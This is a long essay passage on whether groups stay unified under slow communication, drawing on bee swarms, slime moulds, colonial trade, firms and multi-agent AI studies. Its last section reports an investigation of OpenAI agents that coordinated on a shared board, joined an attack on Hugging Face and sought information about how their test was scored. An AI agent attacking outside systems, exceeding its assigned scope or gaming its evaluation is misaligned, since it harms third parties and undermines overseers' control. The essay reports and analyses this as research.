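Signals spread much more slowly through a colony than through a brain. Couzin (2009), in *Collective cognition in animal groups*, describes waves of activity that pass through some ants' nests about every 20 minutes, as moving ants rouse resting ones. The queen bee's signal takes hours to spread. But hours are short compared with the days or weeks in the table, so these colonies meet the condition in the argument from speed. In the formula for a centre and a distant part, a low drift rate makes up for a long delay. The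 rate is low partly because an insect's waxy coat or ovaries can't change in a minute.

This evidence supports the argument less strongly than it may appear to. Natural selection would have removed colonies whose members drifted faster than they could be corrected, so the survivors were bound to satisfy the condition. The experiments also cut contact or changed its content, and none of them only slowed the signal. An experimenter could slow the signal by holding each messenger bee for an hour before letting her rejoin the others, then for longer, and noting when workers began to act as though they had no queen.

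### A swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who hang in a cluster from a branch while they look for a new nest. The whole swarm has to settle in one place, so it can't compromise between two hollow trees, just as the Earth–Mars mind can't compromise between telescopes and a town.

Martin Lindauer described in 1955 how honeybee swarms choose a nest site, and Seeley and others later added detail. A few hundred scouts search the surroundings. A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she dances, and the more bees go to inspect it. Each scout dances less after every return trip and eventually stops, so support for a poor site fades unless new scouts keep taking it up. Once some 20 or 30 scouts are at one site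 at once, they go back and rouse the swarm to fly. The whole process takes from a few hours to several days.

Most scouts inspect only one site, and no bee compares them all. Scouts for the losing sites don't need to be persuaded, because they stop dancing anyway. A swarm can therefore settle a disagreement that messages alone might never resolve, as long as one site gains enough support before the bees run out of time.

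The method occasionally fails. Lindauer saw a swarm take off before its scouts had agreed on a site, and two groups tried to lead it in different directions. The swarm had only one queen, so one group was always without her, and neither could leave with the whole swarm. Scouts choose the destination, but the queen's scent holds the swarm together, and *Chemical Communication in the Honey Bee Society* notes that a swarm soon returns to its old hive if she dies or can't fly.

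Couzin compares collective decisions by animals with those of brains. A quick decision can amplify an early chance event, while taking longer allows more evidence to accumulate. Sticklebacks deal with this by mostly ignoring a change of direction by one neighbour but copying a change by several. Pairs of homing pigeons trained on different routes fly a middle course if the routes are close together, but follow one of the two if the routes are far apart. Groups with two informed factions make the same switch in Couzin's computer models, and they usually follow the larger faction even though no animal knows which is larger.

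His models also contain tipping points. As simulated fish gradually give more weight to their neighbours' direction, the group changes suddenly from a loose swarm to a rotating ring and then to a school moving in one direction. This shows that gradual changes in connection can have abrupt effects on the whole group. But these are changes in how a group moves, so they don't show whether minds merge at a definite point.

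### Slime moulds that divide and rejoin

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei, so it has no separate members to coordinate. It spreads over a surface as a network of tubes. The tubes contract about once every minute or two, pushing fluid back and forth.

Karen Alim and colleagues reported in 2013 that these squeezes form a wave whose length matches the size of the organism, so about one wave spans the whole body, whether the slime mould is small or large. If the rhythm stays the same, the wave must travel faster in a larger body. Growth therefore doesn't have to put distant parts out of step, as it would if coordination moved at a fixed speed. However, a wave of squeezing can travel faster than the fluid it pushes, and the chemicals in that fluid still take longer to cross a larger network.

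When a slime mould's network is cut, each piece seals its edge, develops its own rhythm and goes on feeding. Two pieces that meet can fuse again. In 2016 David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour used fusion to test whether one slime mould could pass on what it had learned. They trained some to cross a salty bridge, which slime moulds normally avoid, and let them fuse with untrained ones. When the researchers separated a pair after one hour, the untrained partner still avoided salt. When they waited three hours, by which time a vein had formed between the two, it crossed as readily as the trained one.

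Refresh therefore took one to three hours here and depended on building a channel. There were two slime moulds before they fused, one while the channel connected them, and two again after they separated. Nothing in the behaviour of the separated pieces suggests that they lost anything except size, which makes *Physarum* an awkward example for anyone who thinks a self must end when its parts separate.

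### Cells and the boundary of a self

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin sets out a theory of how small selves become parts of larger ones. It is broader than the definition of an individual that he and Chris Fields base on cooperation and conflict. He defines a goal as a state that a system works to restore after a disturbance, as a thermostat restores a temperature. A self is as large as the goals it can pursue. A single cell regulates conditions inside and just around itself over a short time, while the cells of a salamander's leg together rebuild a missing foot and stop when it is finished.

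In Levin's account, cells join into a larger self mainly through gap junctions, which are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. A cell can recognise that a signal from outside came from elsewhere, but a signal through a gap junction carries no mark of its origin, so the cell can't distinguish what happened to its neighbour from what happened to itself. Schechter made a similar argument about the hemispheres of a split brain.

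If the channels close, Levin expects the self to shrink. A cell cut off from its neighbours would pursue only its own goals, such as dividing and moving towards food, and would treat the rest of the body as its surroundings. This is how he explains some cancers. Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno reported in 1966 that cells in rat liver tumours lacked the electrical coupling that joins healthy liver cells. By itself this is only a correlation, since tumours might lose their coupling after they form.

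In 2011 Douglas Blackiston and colleagues in Levin's laboratory used a drug to change the voltage across the membranes of certain scattered cells in frog embryos. Pigment cells elsewhere in the tadpoles then multiplied, changed shape and invaded tissues where they don't belong, although the researchers had not damaged their DNA. Two years later, Brook Chernet and Levin gave frog embryos human cancer genes that cause tumour-like growths. Fewer growths appeared when the researchers also made the cells keep a more normal voltage, even though the cells still produced the genes' harmful proteins.

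These experiments show that electrical signals between cells can start or restrain tumour-like growth, but they changed voltage, which affects much else besides coupling. Some brain cancers even build gap junctions with healthy cells and use them to grow, so being connected does not guarantee that a cell will serve the body's goals. Speed hardly enters into Levin's theory. A limb takes weeks to grow, and he focuses on whether the cells are connected.

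Experiments on flatworms show that a short break in communication between cells can have lasting effects. If researchers cut a flatworm and block its gap junctions, the channels between its cells, for a couple of days, some pieces regrow with a head at each end. If these worms are cut again weeks later, in plain water, they regrow two heads again. The channels are open by then and the cells are coordinating, but they build a different body from the original. Restoring contact to the Earth–Mars mind after a blackout might likewise restore agreement without restoring the original goal.

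### Is a colony an individual?

The entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued around 1910 that an ant colony is an organism. Metanexus' *Swarms, Colonies, Flocks, and Schools* sets out Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson's modern version of the comparison, in which colony members correspond to cells, castes to organs, food-sharing to circulation, and recognition labels to part of the immune system. Some termites build a mound above the nest that acts as a kind of lung, using the wind to ventilate the nest. They need the ventilation because the fungus that digests their food needs five times as much oxygen as they do.

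The best reason to call a colony an individual is that it lives, reproduces and dies as a unit. A worker bee can't mate or survive for long alone, and a colony without a queen puts its last resources into males before it dies. Colonies can also reorganise after a loss. In *Bumble bee workers adopt novel behavioral roles and reshape their social networks*, researchers divided colonies and left one part without a queen. The queenless workers interacted more, some took on queen-like roles, and the network of contacts became less centralised.

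But the interests of colony members differ in ways that those of healthy cells in a body do not. A honeybee queen mates with several males, so many workers are half-sisters. A worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to a half-sister's, which gives her a reason to eat that half-sister's eggs. The colony's unity depends partly on this policing. Bodies also suppress cells that work against the whole, so some conflict can't be enough to stop a colony from being an individual. But Fields and Levin require an individual to have less internal conflict than its components. There is probably less conflict among a bee's cells than among the bees in a hive, so on a strict reading the hive is not an individual, although the bee is.

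Supercolonies make it harder to say where one individual ends. If the boundary depends on tolerance between ants, one individual may extend across much of California, but if it depends on joint action, each cluster of nests that exchanges workers is a separate individual. Biologists can choose whichever boundary suits their purpose, since the right one may differ for evolution, nest-building and defence.

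Telling nestmates from strangers would not give a colony a sense of self. An ant that attacks a stranger compares its smell with a template in the ant's own nervous system. The immune system similarly distinguishes a person's cells from foreign ones, but that isn't how the person knows who she is. According to Hölldobler and Wilson, no worker's brain contains a plan of the society, so the colony may have no self-model for slow signals to break up.

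When a crowded hive divides, each worker is responding only to how much of the queen's signal reaches her. A weak queen in a small hive can produce the same response, so the division is poor evidence that the colony has even a simple form of self-knowledge. Better evidence would be a colony that distinguished what it had done from what had happened to it. To test this, researchers could warm one hive with a heater and let the bees in another warm theirs to the same temperature by shivering. If the two colonies later behaved differently in a way that no bee's own experience or fatigue could explain, that would be some reason to look for a self at the level of the colony.

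## Evidence from states and companies with slow communication

Unlike a bee, a general can carry written orders for future events. States and trading companies relied on such orders before the telegraph, when a message could spend weeks or months at sea. Their history is a rough test of whether a group agent can remain one agent while its parts are out of contact.

### The Battle of New Orleans

British and American negotiators signed a treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814 to end the War of 1812. Fifteen days later, a British army under Major-General Edward Pakenham attacked the American lines outside New Orleans. The attack failed, and Pakenham was killed. According to the National Park Service's *War's End*, a British ship brought the treaty to New York on 11 February, and the two countries exchanged ratified copies on 17 February. In the usual account, the British army had not heard about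 the treaty, so it fought for a goal Britain had already given up.

The documents don't quite fit that story. The National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* ends hostilities only when both sides have ratified it, so the two countries were still at war on 8 January. The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011) includes a secret letter that Lord Bathurst, the British war secretary, wrote to Pakenham two months before the treaty. Bathurst warned him that he might hear of a signed peace during the campaign, but that the American president might still refuse to ratify it. He told Pakenham to keep fighting until he had official news of ratification, but not to risk serious losses for a small advantage.

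These orders told Pakenham what news should make him stop. Ronald Drez, the historian who found them in the British archives, overstated them when he told the Associated Press (2015) that they instructed Pakenham to "pay no attention" to a peace treaty. So on 8 January, Pakenham and the government in London had the same policy, although neither knew what the other was doing.

The delay still caused the battle. The Americans took six days to ratify the treaty once it reached New York. If a telegraph had delivered it on the day of signing and ratification had still taken six days, the war would have ended on 30 December, before the battle. The British state nevertheless acted consistently at New Orleans, so latency worsened its results without reducing its unity.

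The negotiators also allowed for slow news at sea. Each country had to return any ship it captured after a deadline, and the number of days allowed depended on how long news would take to arrive.

| Place of capture | Days allowed after ratification |
|---|---|
| North American coast and nearby Atlantic | 12 |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 |
| Baltic and Mediterranean | 40 |
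| South Atlantic as far as the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Elsewhere south of the equator | 90 |
| Rest of the world | 120 |

On 30 June 1815, 133 days after the peace treaty was ratified, the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small armed East India Company ship, off Java. The captain of the *Nautilus* had official confirmation of the peace and sent a boat to tell the Americans. The American commander, Lewis Warrington, ordered him to lower his flag and opened fire when he refused, killing or wounding fifteen people. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i* explains that Warrington suspected a trick. The USS Constitution Museum (2015) gives a less flattering account, in which he wavered when he heard the news but was determined to have "a little brush" with the British. Warrington returned the ship the next day, and an American court of inquiry cleared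 him.

In this case the message had arrived, but Warrington either didn't believe it, because it came from the enemy, or didn't want to. Bathurst had guarded against disbelief by promising Pakenham that an authorised person would bring the news. Neither that arrangement nor a faster ship would help with a commander who would rather fight.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is a longer test of unity than a war of a few months, because it ran a business for more than two centuries under worse delays. It received its royal charter in 1600 and sent out its first fleet in 1601. Its ships and trading posts in Asia were often six to eight months from London, so getting an answer to a question could take more than a year. The directors also depended on their employees for news, and ships' officers carried the reports home. If a captain cheated, years could pass before the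 directors could punish him.

Many captains did cheat. The directors wanted each ship to sail to a trading post, load the goods waiting there and come straight home, but captains preferred to stay in Asia and use the Company's ships to trade on their own account, buying in one port and selling in another. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, studied how this affected the Company's trade. They used records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to map a network in which two ports were linked if a ship had sailed from one to the other.

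Captains did not record their private trading, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. By this measure, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 involved private trade. Private trading needed local knowledge, and the measure counts about two-thirds of the voyages whose captains had previously visited four or more of the relevant regions, but only about a quarter of those whose captains had visited none. Some captains in the second group may have been slow rather than trading privately, since inexperienced captains often missed the season for sailing home.

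The private voyages kept the Company's Asian ports connected. When Erikson and Bearman removed these voyages from the networks for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the ports split into two groups with no voyage between them. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations always left the network better connected, so the split was not just the effect of having fewer voyages. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. The Company gained a network of markets that its directors had not planned, with several routes between the markets for goods and news about prices.

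The Dutch East India Company tried to control its agents more closely. It ran its Asian business from a single headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta, which put agents much nearer to someone who could give them orders. It also refused to let employees trade privately between Asian ports. According to Erikson and Bearman, the officials in Batavia relied on existing business and failed to pursue new markets, such as direct trade with China, and the Dutch gradually lost ground to the English. The two companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that local freedom was why the English did better. But it doesn't support the idea that a scattered organisation does best by shortening the distance to its centre.

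### Disobedience or design

If the captains' trading was drift, the Company survived a great deal of it. But the trading may have been part of how the Company worked, in which case the Company looks more like a distributed self, held together by something other than agreement with London.

The directors saw it as disobedience. Their letters demanded "quick despatch", and they offered bonuses to captains who came home on time. They leased their ships and paid a fee for every delay, and these fees may have cost up to 36 per cent of a season's profits. Captains could also pursue business that the Company officially avoided. In 1753, when the Company was not officially in the slave trade, Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, bought 74 enslaved people in Madagascar and took on board 71 more from another ship. He then missed his season and stayed an extra year at the Company's expense.

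Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, finds that private trade and the threat of dismissal together kept employees to their contracts, while salaries and the bonds they signed beforehand did little. An employee who could grow rich by trading with the Company's resources had a lot to lose if dismissed. The two accounts are compatible. The directors could allow some private trade because it kept people loyal, and still object when a captain kept a ship for an extra year.

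Neither account describes drift in the strict sense, which requires a part's goals to change. Captains already wanted to make money when they left London, and distance only gave them the chance. In 1682 Edward Barlow, a first mate who later became a captain and private trader, complained that the Company made employees swear not to trade in its goods so that it could keep all the gains. He left it to others' consciences whether they had kept the oath. He called the employees "us" and the Company "they", whereas Pettit's account of a group's self requires members to think of the group's commitments as "ours". One sailor's complaint is weak evidence about thousands of people, however.

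The directors eventually regained control over the captains, mainly because ignoring London became less rewarding. This required little change in coordination time. Voyages did become shorter, but Erikson and Bearman attribute this less to better technology than to the Company's growing control over its routes. After its victory at Plassey in 1757, the Company began to build an empire in India and had far more resources to enforce its orders. In the 1780s it reformed the system under which captains had bought and sold their posts. Private trade had also become less profitable as competitors arrived.

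Some of the Company's sharpest divisions were in London itself. During a dispute over its monopoly and over seats on its governing committee, a rival company formed and began to set up its own trade in Asia. The original company forced a merger, and Erikson and Bearman treat the result as the same company because its board carried over. Officials in London could also disagree over routine letters. The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked for the Company from 1823 to 1858 and drafted about one despatch a week on relations with India's princely states. *John Stuart Mill and Royal India* (2009) reports that he kept a list of his drafts and later crossed out those he wanted to disown after heavy revisions by the directors or by the Board of Control, the government body that supervised the directors. Slow ships therefore can't explain all of the Company's divisions, because people who worked in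 the same city could not always agree on what the Company wanted.

The Company's survival therefore counts against the claim that a group agent needs to coordinate faster than its members' aims diverge, but only moderately. The Company is famous partly because it lasted, and a fair test would include the trading companies that collapsed. Erikson and Bearman measured how well ships connected ports, and captains who each wanted a profit could produce a well-connected network without sharing a purpose. The best argument for a distributed identity is that the captains could not have done this without the Company's ships, money, trading posts and protection, which gave them a reason to remain its employees even when they ignored its orders.

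### When communication gets cheaper

If slow communication moves decisions away from the centre, better communication should bring them back. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013), using about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They reasoned that a manager can either solve a problem alone or ask someone higher up. Easier communication would encourage asking, so senior managers would make more of the decisions, while easier access to information would help local managers solve problems and decide more themselves.

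In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers combined the four answers into a score for each manager's autonomy and matched it with commercial data on the firm's technology. Their measure of communication technology was intranets, the private data lines that connect a firm's sites, and their measure of information technology was enterprise resource planning, software that combines a firm's records on orders, stocks, staff and finance.

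Managers in firms with an intranet scored about 0.19 standard deviations lower on autonomy than managers in similar firms without one. Those in firms with the planning software scored about 0.19 higher, also a modest difference. Production workers in firms with an intranet had less autonomy too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Firms that already wanted central control might have been more likely to install intranets. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used national differences in the price of data lines, which a single firm can't influence, and compared industries that rely on intranets with those that don't. For the planning software, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading supplier, is based, because nearby firms were more likely to adopt the software. They report that both methods strengthened their results.

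The planning software resembles the written charter. When everyone can consult the same up-to-date record, a distant manager can make a sensible decision without asking the centre. Better technology can therefore help a group act as one either by letting the centre decide more or by letting the parts decide well on their own.

However, the study provides little evidence about latency. Firms without an intranet in 2006 still had telephones, so firms differed mainly in the cost and ease of communicating, not in whether an answer took seconds or months. If intranets mattered because they overcame distance, their effect should also have been larger where the plant and headquarters were on different sites, but Bloom and colleagues found no sign of this. Their opening example, which does concern distance, is that a century ago an ambassador could decide even on war and peace, whereas today's ambassadors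 rarely make major decisions. But ambassadors already had the telegraph by then, and even in 1814 the negotiators at Ghent could not end a war with their signatures alone.

The autonomy score also measures who makes a decision, not whether the rest of the firm agrees with it. When headquarters decides everything, many managers may still think its decisions are wrong. On List and Pettit's theory, a firm that delegates can be as much an agent as one that doesn't. The results are consistent with the view that the speed and cost of communication affect how a group agent organises itself but don't determine whether a group is an agent.

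### Loyalties from outside the group

All of this evidence concerns unity of policy. The date a treaty reached New York can't show whether Britain or the United States had a single stream of experience, or any experience at all.

The members of these groups also had ties that the groups did not create. Pakenham had joined the army at 16 and had served under his brother-in-law, the Duke of Wellington, so he would probably have understood what London wanted without a letter for every case. A captain in the Indian Ocean could ignore the directors for a year, but to enjoy his fortune at home, he had to return to a country where they had influence and courts could enforce his bond. Law, family and the hope of going home all worked as refresh without depending on the speed of the Company's mail.

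A group mind divided between Earth and Mars might lack comparable constraints. If each half were permanently settled on its own planet, neither would need to go home to the other, and no outside court could enforce an agreement between them. The Company's record is a better guide to a Martian outpost whose staff expect to return to Earth than to a Martian half that intends to stay.

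## Evidence from groups of AI agents

An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching files or running programs. A developer can start a thousand agents from a single file, as Shulman's operators could with their emulations. These copies have no families, courts or home country to hold them together, but they start with the same abilities and inclinations, which makes them far more alike than any two sea captains were. They can also send one another text in seconds. They drift apart because each works from its own context, the text that includes its instructions, the results of its actions and any messages it has read. Two copies with different contexts can pursue different plans even though the file never changes.

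Groups of identical AI agents with fast links help to separate causes that are hard to tell apart in historical cases. A trading company might have broken up because its ships were slow or because its members differed in character and upbringing. If a group of these agents fails to act as one, neither of those can be the cause.

### One agent or eighteen

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah, all with the same genes and all growing from one root system. Each trunk is in one sense an individual, since it can be cut down without killing the rest, but the whole grove may be the largest organism on Earth. A cutting planted far away would share Pando's genes but not its roots. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls the question of what counts as an individual AI the Pando problem. The individual might be the model's file, a single running copy, or the character the model presents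 in many separate conversations. This question rarely arises for people, because a person's body, memories and motives normally stay together.

Whether a group of AIs counts as one agent or many has legal consequences. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional case set in 2030, in which a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet connection. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes might be one agent, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

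Arbel and colleagues want the law to count agents by their goals, so that a penalty falls on something it can deter. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

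On this test, neither the speed of the links between two copies nor their common origin matters. Two copies told to "pass your own test" have identical instructions but want different things, like two runners who each want to win. Agents that start out identical may therefore be more like the indifferent twins than the devoted ones.

Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It could hold money and computing power, and every official action would need the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. If this worked, the law would not need a way to count the agents, because the companies would sort themselves into units with stable goals. This is a prediction about incentives, and the example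 of the East India Company's captains suggests that sharing a company's resources doesn't always produce a shared goal.

### Rules that never apply together

Even a single agent may lack a unified self. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software must supply its name, role and rules as text each time. Perrier and Bennett count a rule as active only if it can affect the agent's next decision, so a rule in storage doesn't count, even if the software could look it up.

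The Arpeggio score is the share of time windows in which every element of the agent's identity is active at some point. The Chord score is the share in which all of them are active at once. If an agent's software supplied a privacy rule and a budget rule on alternate steps, the agent would score 100 per cent on Arpeggio, for windows of two steps or more, and zero on Chord. It could pass a quiz on its rules without ever applying both to the same decision.

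A better memory system might not help, because a question about investments may not prompt the software to retrieve the agent's safety rules. Perrier and Bennett have not applied the scores to real agents, so nobody knows how common the problem is. The same problem could arise between an agent and its group. A rule on a shared message board guides an agent's next action only if the rule is in the agent's context when it acts, no matter how quickly the message first arrived.

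### Coordination without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether agents could coordinate without communicating. In each round of a guessing game, every agent in a group names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden total. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

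Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If all ten guess 5, the sum is too low at 50, and if they all guess 6, it is too high at 60, so they can swing between the two indefinitely. They could win if five guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but identical agents with identical information have no obvious way to decide who guesses which number.

Kulveit worries that similar AI systems might coordinate without messages, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. That works when every agent should do the same thing, but similarity is a problem in Riedl's game, where agents need to make different choices. In 7,150 preliminary trials with groups of 3 to 15 agents, the groups did better when he made the model's output more random. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

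The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The remaining groups received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl measured coordination by how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the whole group's next error. In the groups with only the rules or with personas alone, the guesses predicted essentially nothing. In the groups whose agents had to think about one another, the guesses predicted significantly more, and the agents settled into more distinct roles. But these groups did not win significantly more often. Success was more likely only when the agents' guesses both overlapped in the information they carried and complemented one another.

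The pattern was similar with three other capable models. A smaller model, Llama 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, and some agents running Qwen3 got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to fit their own strategy to the group's feedback. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's method as a way to check the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

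These groups coordinated without any link between their members, which is what matters for the argument from speed. All ten agents received the same feedback in every round, much as both halves of a split brain received the same input from a film. The game also shows that a group may need its parts to differ, since ten agents in perfect agreement would share one current state and keep losing. Riedl warns against taking the results as a sign of consciousness, because much simpler systems can produce the same statistical patterns.

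### How group size changes a group's choice

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups whose members interact, but only in pairs. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its instructions don't describe the wider group. Most groups still eventually settle on one word.

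To study groups too large to run directly, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history. An agent that remembers five encounters can have any of 1,365 histories. They checked that simulations based on these probabilities closely matched groups of real models, then used the probabilities to simulate encounters in the larger groups.

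Larger groups were more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in about 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred and practically all runs with a thousand. Agents running Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As with Pettit's worker-owners, the group reached a result that its members had not favoured at the start, and no agent had to represent the group for it to do so.

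The groups also coordinated quickly even as they grew. Flint and colleagues measured time in rounds, each with as many encounters as there were agents. In groups of intermediate size, each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of rounds to the typical time to agreement. Beyond a certain size, that time levelled off. If the encounters in a round happen at the same time, a very large group need not take much longer to agree than a moderately large one.

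In some cases, though, more time would not have helped. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". For "less" and "more", the mathematics shows that agreement on either word is unstable, so a group close to agreement moves away from it. These agents stayed divided because of how they responded to one another, not because they had trouble hearing one another.

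A preference for a word is very different from a shared goal or a view of oneself. None of these experiments gave agents a reason to form a lasting group, and Riedl's and Flint's agents could not have formed one even with a reason.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills in which each was meant to work alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and roughly 95 per cent of these were copies of a single research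 model.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they left much of the reading to other AI agents. They warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why any agent acted as it did.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and one of them posted a request for help on the board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

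The group changed its aims quickly too. Early on 11 July, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in that effort at the time, and by the afternoon the vast majority were. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

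| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared tools or access | 66 |
| Curiosity about what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

Although nobody checked these classifications closely, they suggest that the agents acted more like a crowd than a mind. Most of the agents had the same problem, and they all heard about the same opportunity at about the same time. Only a quarter seem to have joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour.

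### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing shared work. HOLD was a request to leave something alone, VETO blocked a proposal, STOP was a call to end an activity, and an "owner" looked after a particular file or project. Once, a team's file vanished while its owner, B, was not responding. Another agent, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could put the file in place. D looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when no one vetoed it. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

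A veto works only if other agents have time to use it. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and proceeded when none arrived. This fits the argument from speed on a small scale, since the agent acted before the group could coordinate. At other times the veto did restrain agents. One asked the board whether it could email a stranger to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

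New conventions spread much more slowly than messages. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. According to Wijk and colleagues, the first clear case of an agent copying the practice came about eight hours after that, roughly 13 hours after the first mailbox.

One agent also found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys for checking their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signature without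 checking it. Agents that need signatures to know who sent a message are more like colleagues in a large office than parts of one mind.

### Coordinators and sacrifices

About ten hours after the board began, its founder, PHASEONE10841, handed its notes to a newcomer that called itself PHASEONE[big] and had the same task but much more computing time left. (The brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI withheld.) While active, PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. But it did not command the whole group. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest when the attack produced nothing it could use.

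Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their chances, so that others could learn from the results. KAM1196A agreed to one, writing "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A apparently went through with it. An agent called 49903 weighed a similar risk and called off its experiment minutes before finishing its task.

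These sacrifices differ from those of Shulman's emulations, which would accept deletion for a shared cause. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left, and several volunteers believed they could no longer pass their tests anyway. The agents hesitated, bargained and calculated what they could lose, which suggests that each still had a goal of its own.

Activity dropped sharply after about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those the investigators had identified as main coordinators of the attack. The drop can't show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped at the same moment and the attack had yielded little of use to the agents that remained. Something outside the group probably shut down the agents that stopped.

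The group's customs could outlast its members. A later set of agents found the board after 13 July and began to sign messages as the earlier ones had. Some of the group's organisation didn't need a record. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, but by the end of 8 July new agents had created two more. Wijk and colleagues note that the busier one started about five hours after the other, and its founder did not know the other existed. Copies of one model in the same situation seem to have found the same solution separately. But OpenAI's agents had used such boards during training since May, so training may have strengthened the habit.

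On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, hundreds of thousands of agents could also exchange messages quickly, but they coordinated little. This counts against the idea that fast links alone turn many agents into one. The Moltbook agents worked for many different people, whereas the agents on the July board were nearly all copies of one model with similar tasks and the same obstacle. The two groups differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Nobody slowed down the July group's links, so it is unknown whether they needed to be so fast.

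### An authority without a self

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) distinguishes the message board, which was only a place to leave text, from "the Board", the social order the agents built there. He argues that the Board had authority. Agents created its rules through thousands of small exchanges, and those who came later found the rules already in force and treated them as reasons to act. They sometimes took their concerns to the Board instead of to a human. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which consist entirely of what individuals do but still limit what each can do.

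He does not think the Board was a person. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for reaching decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible. It therefore does not qualify as a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. A party's rules and votes settle what it has decided, even when its members disagree, but nothing settled what the Board as a whole had decided. The Board was closer to a distributed self than to a unified one, since its roles and records lasted while its members came and went.

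A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the group had any self. Drivers stop at red lights because of a rule other people made, but they don't think the traffic has a mind. An agent that respected a HOLD may only have wanted to avoid breaking something it needed. KAM1196A's case is harder to explain this way because it gave the collective's expectations as a reason to act against its own interest, although the pressure still came from particular, named agents.

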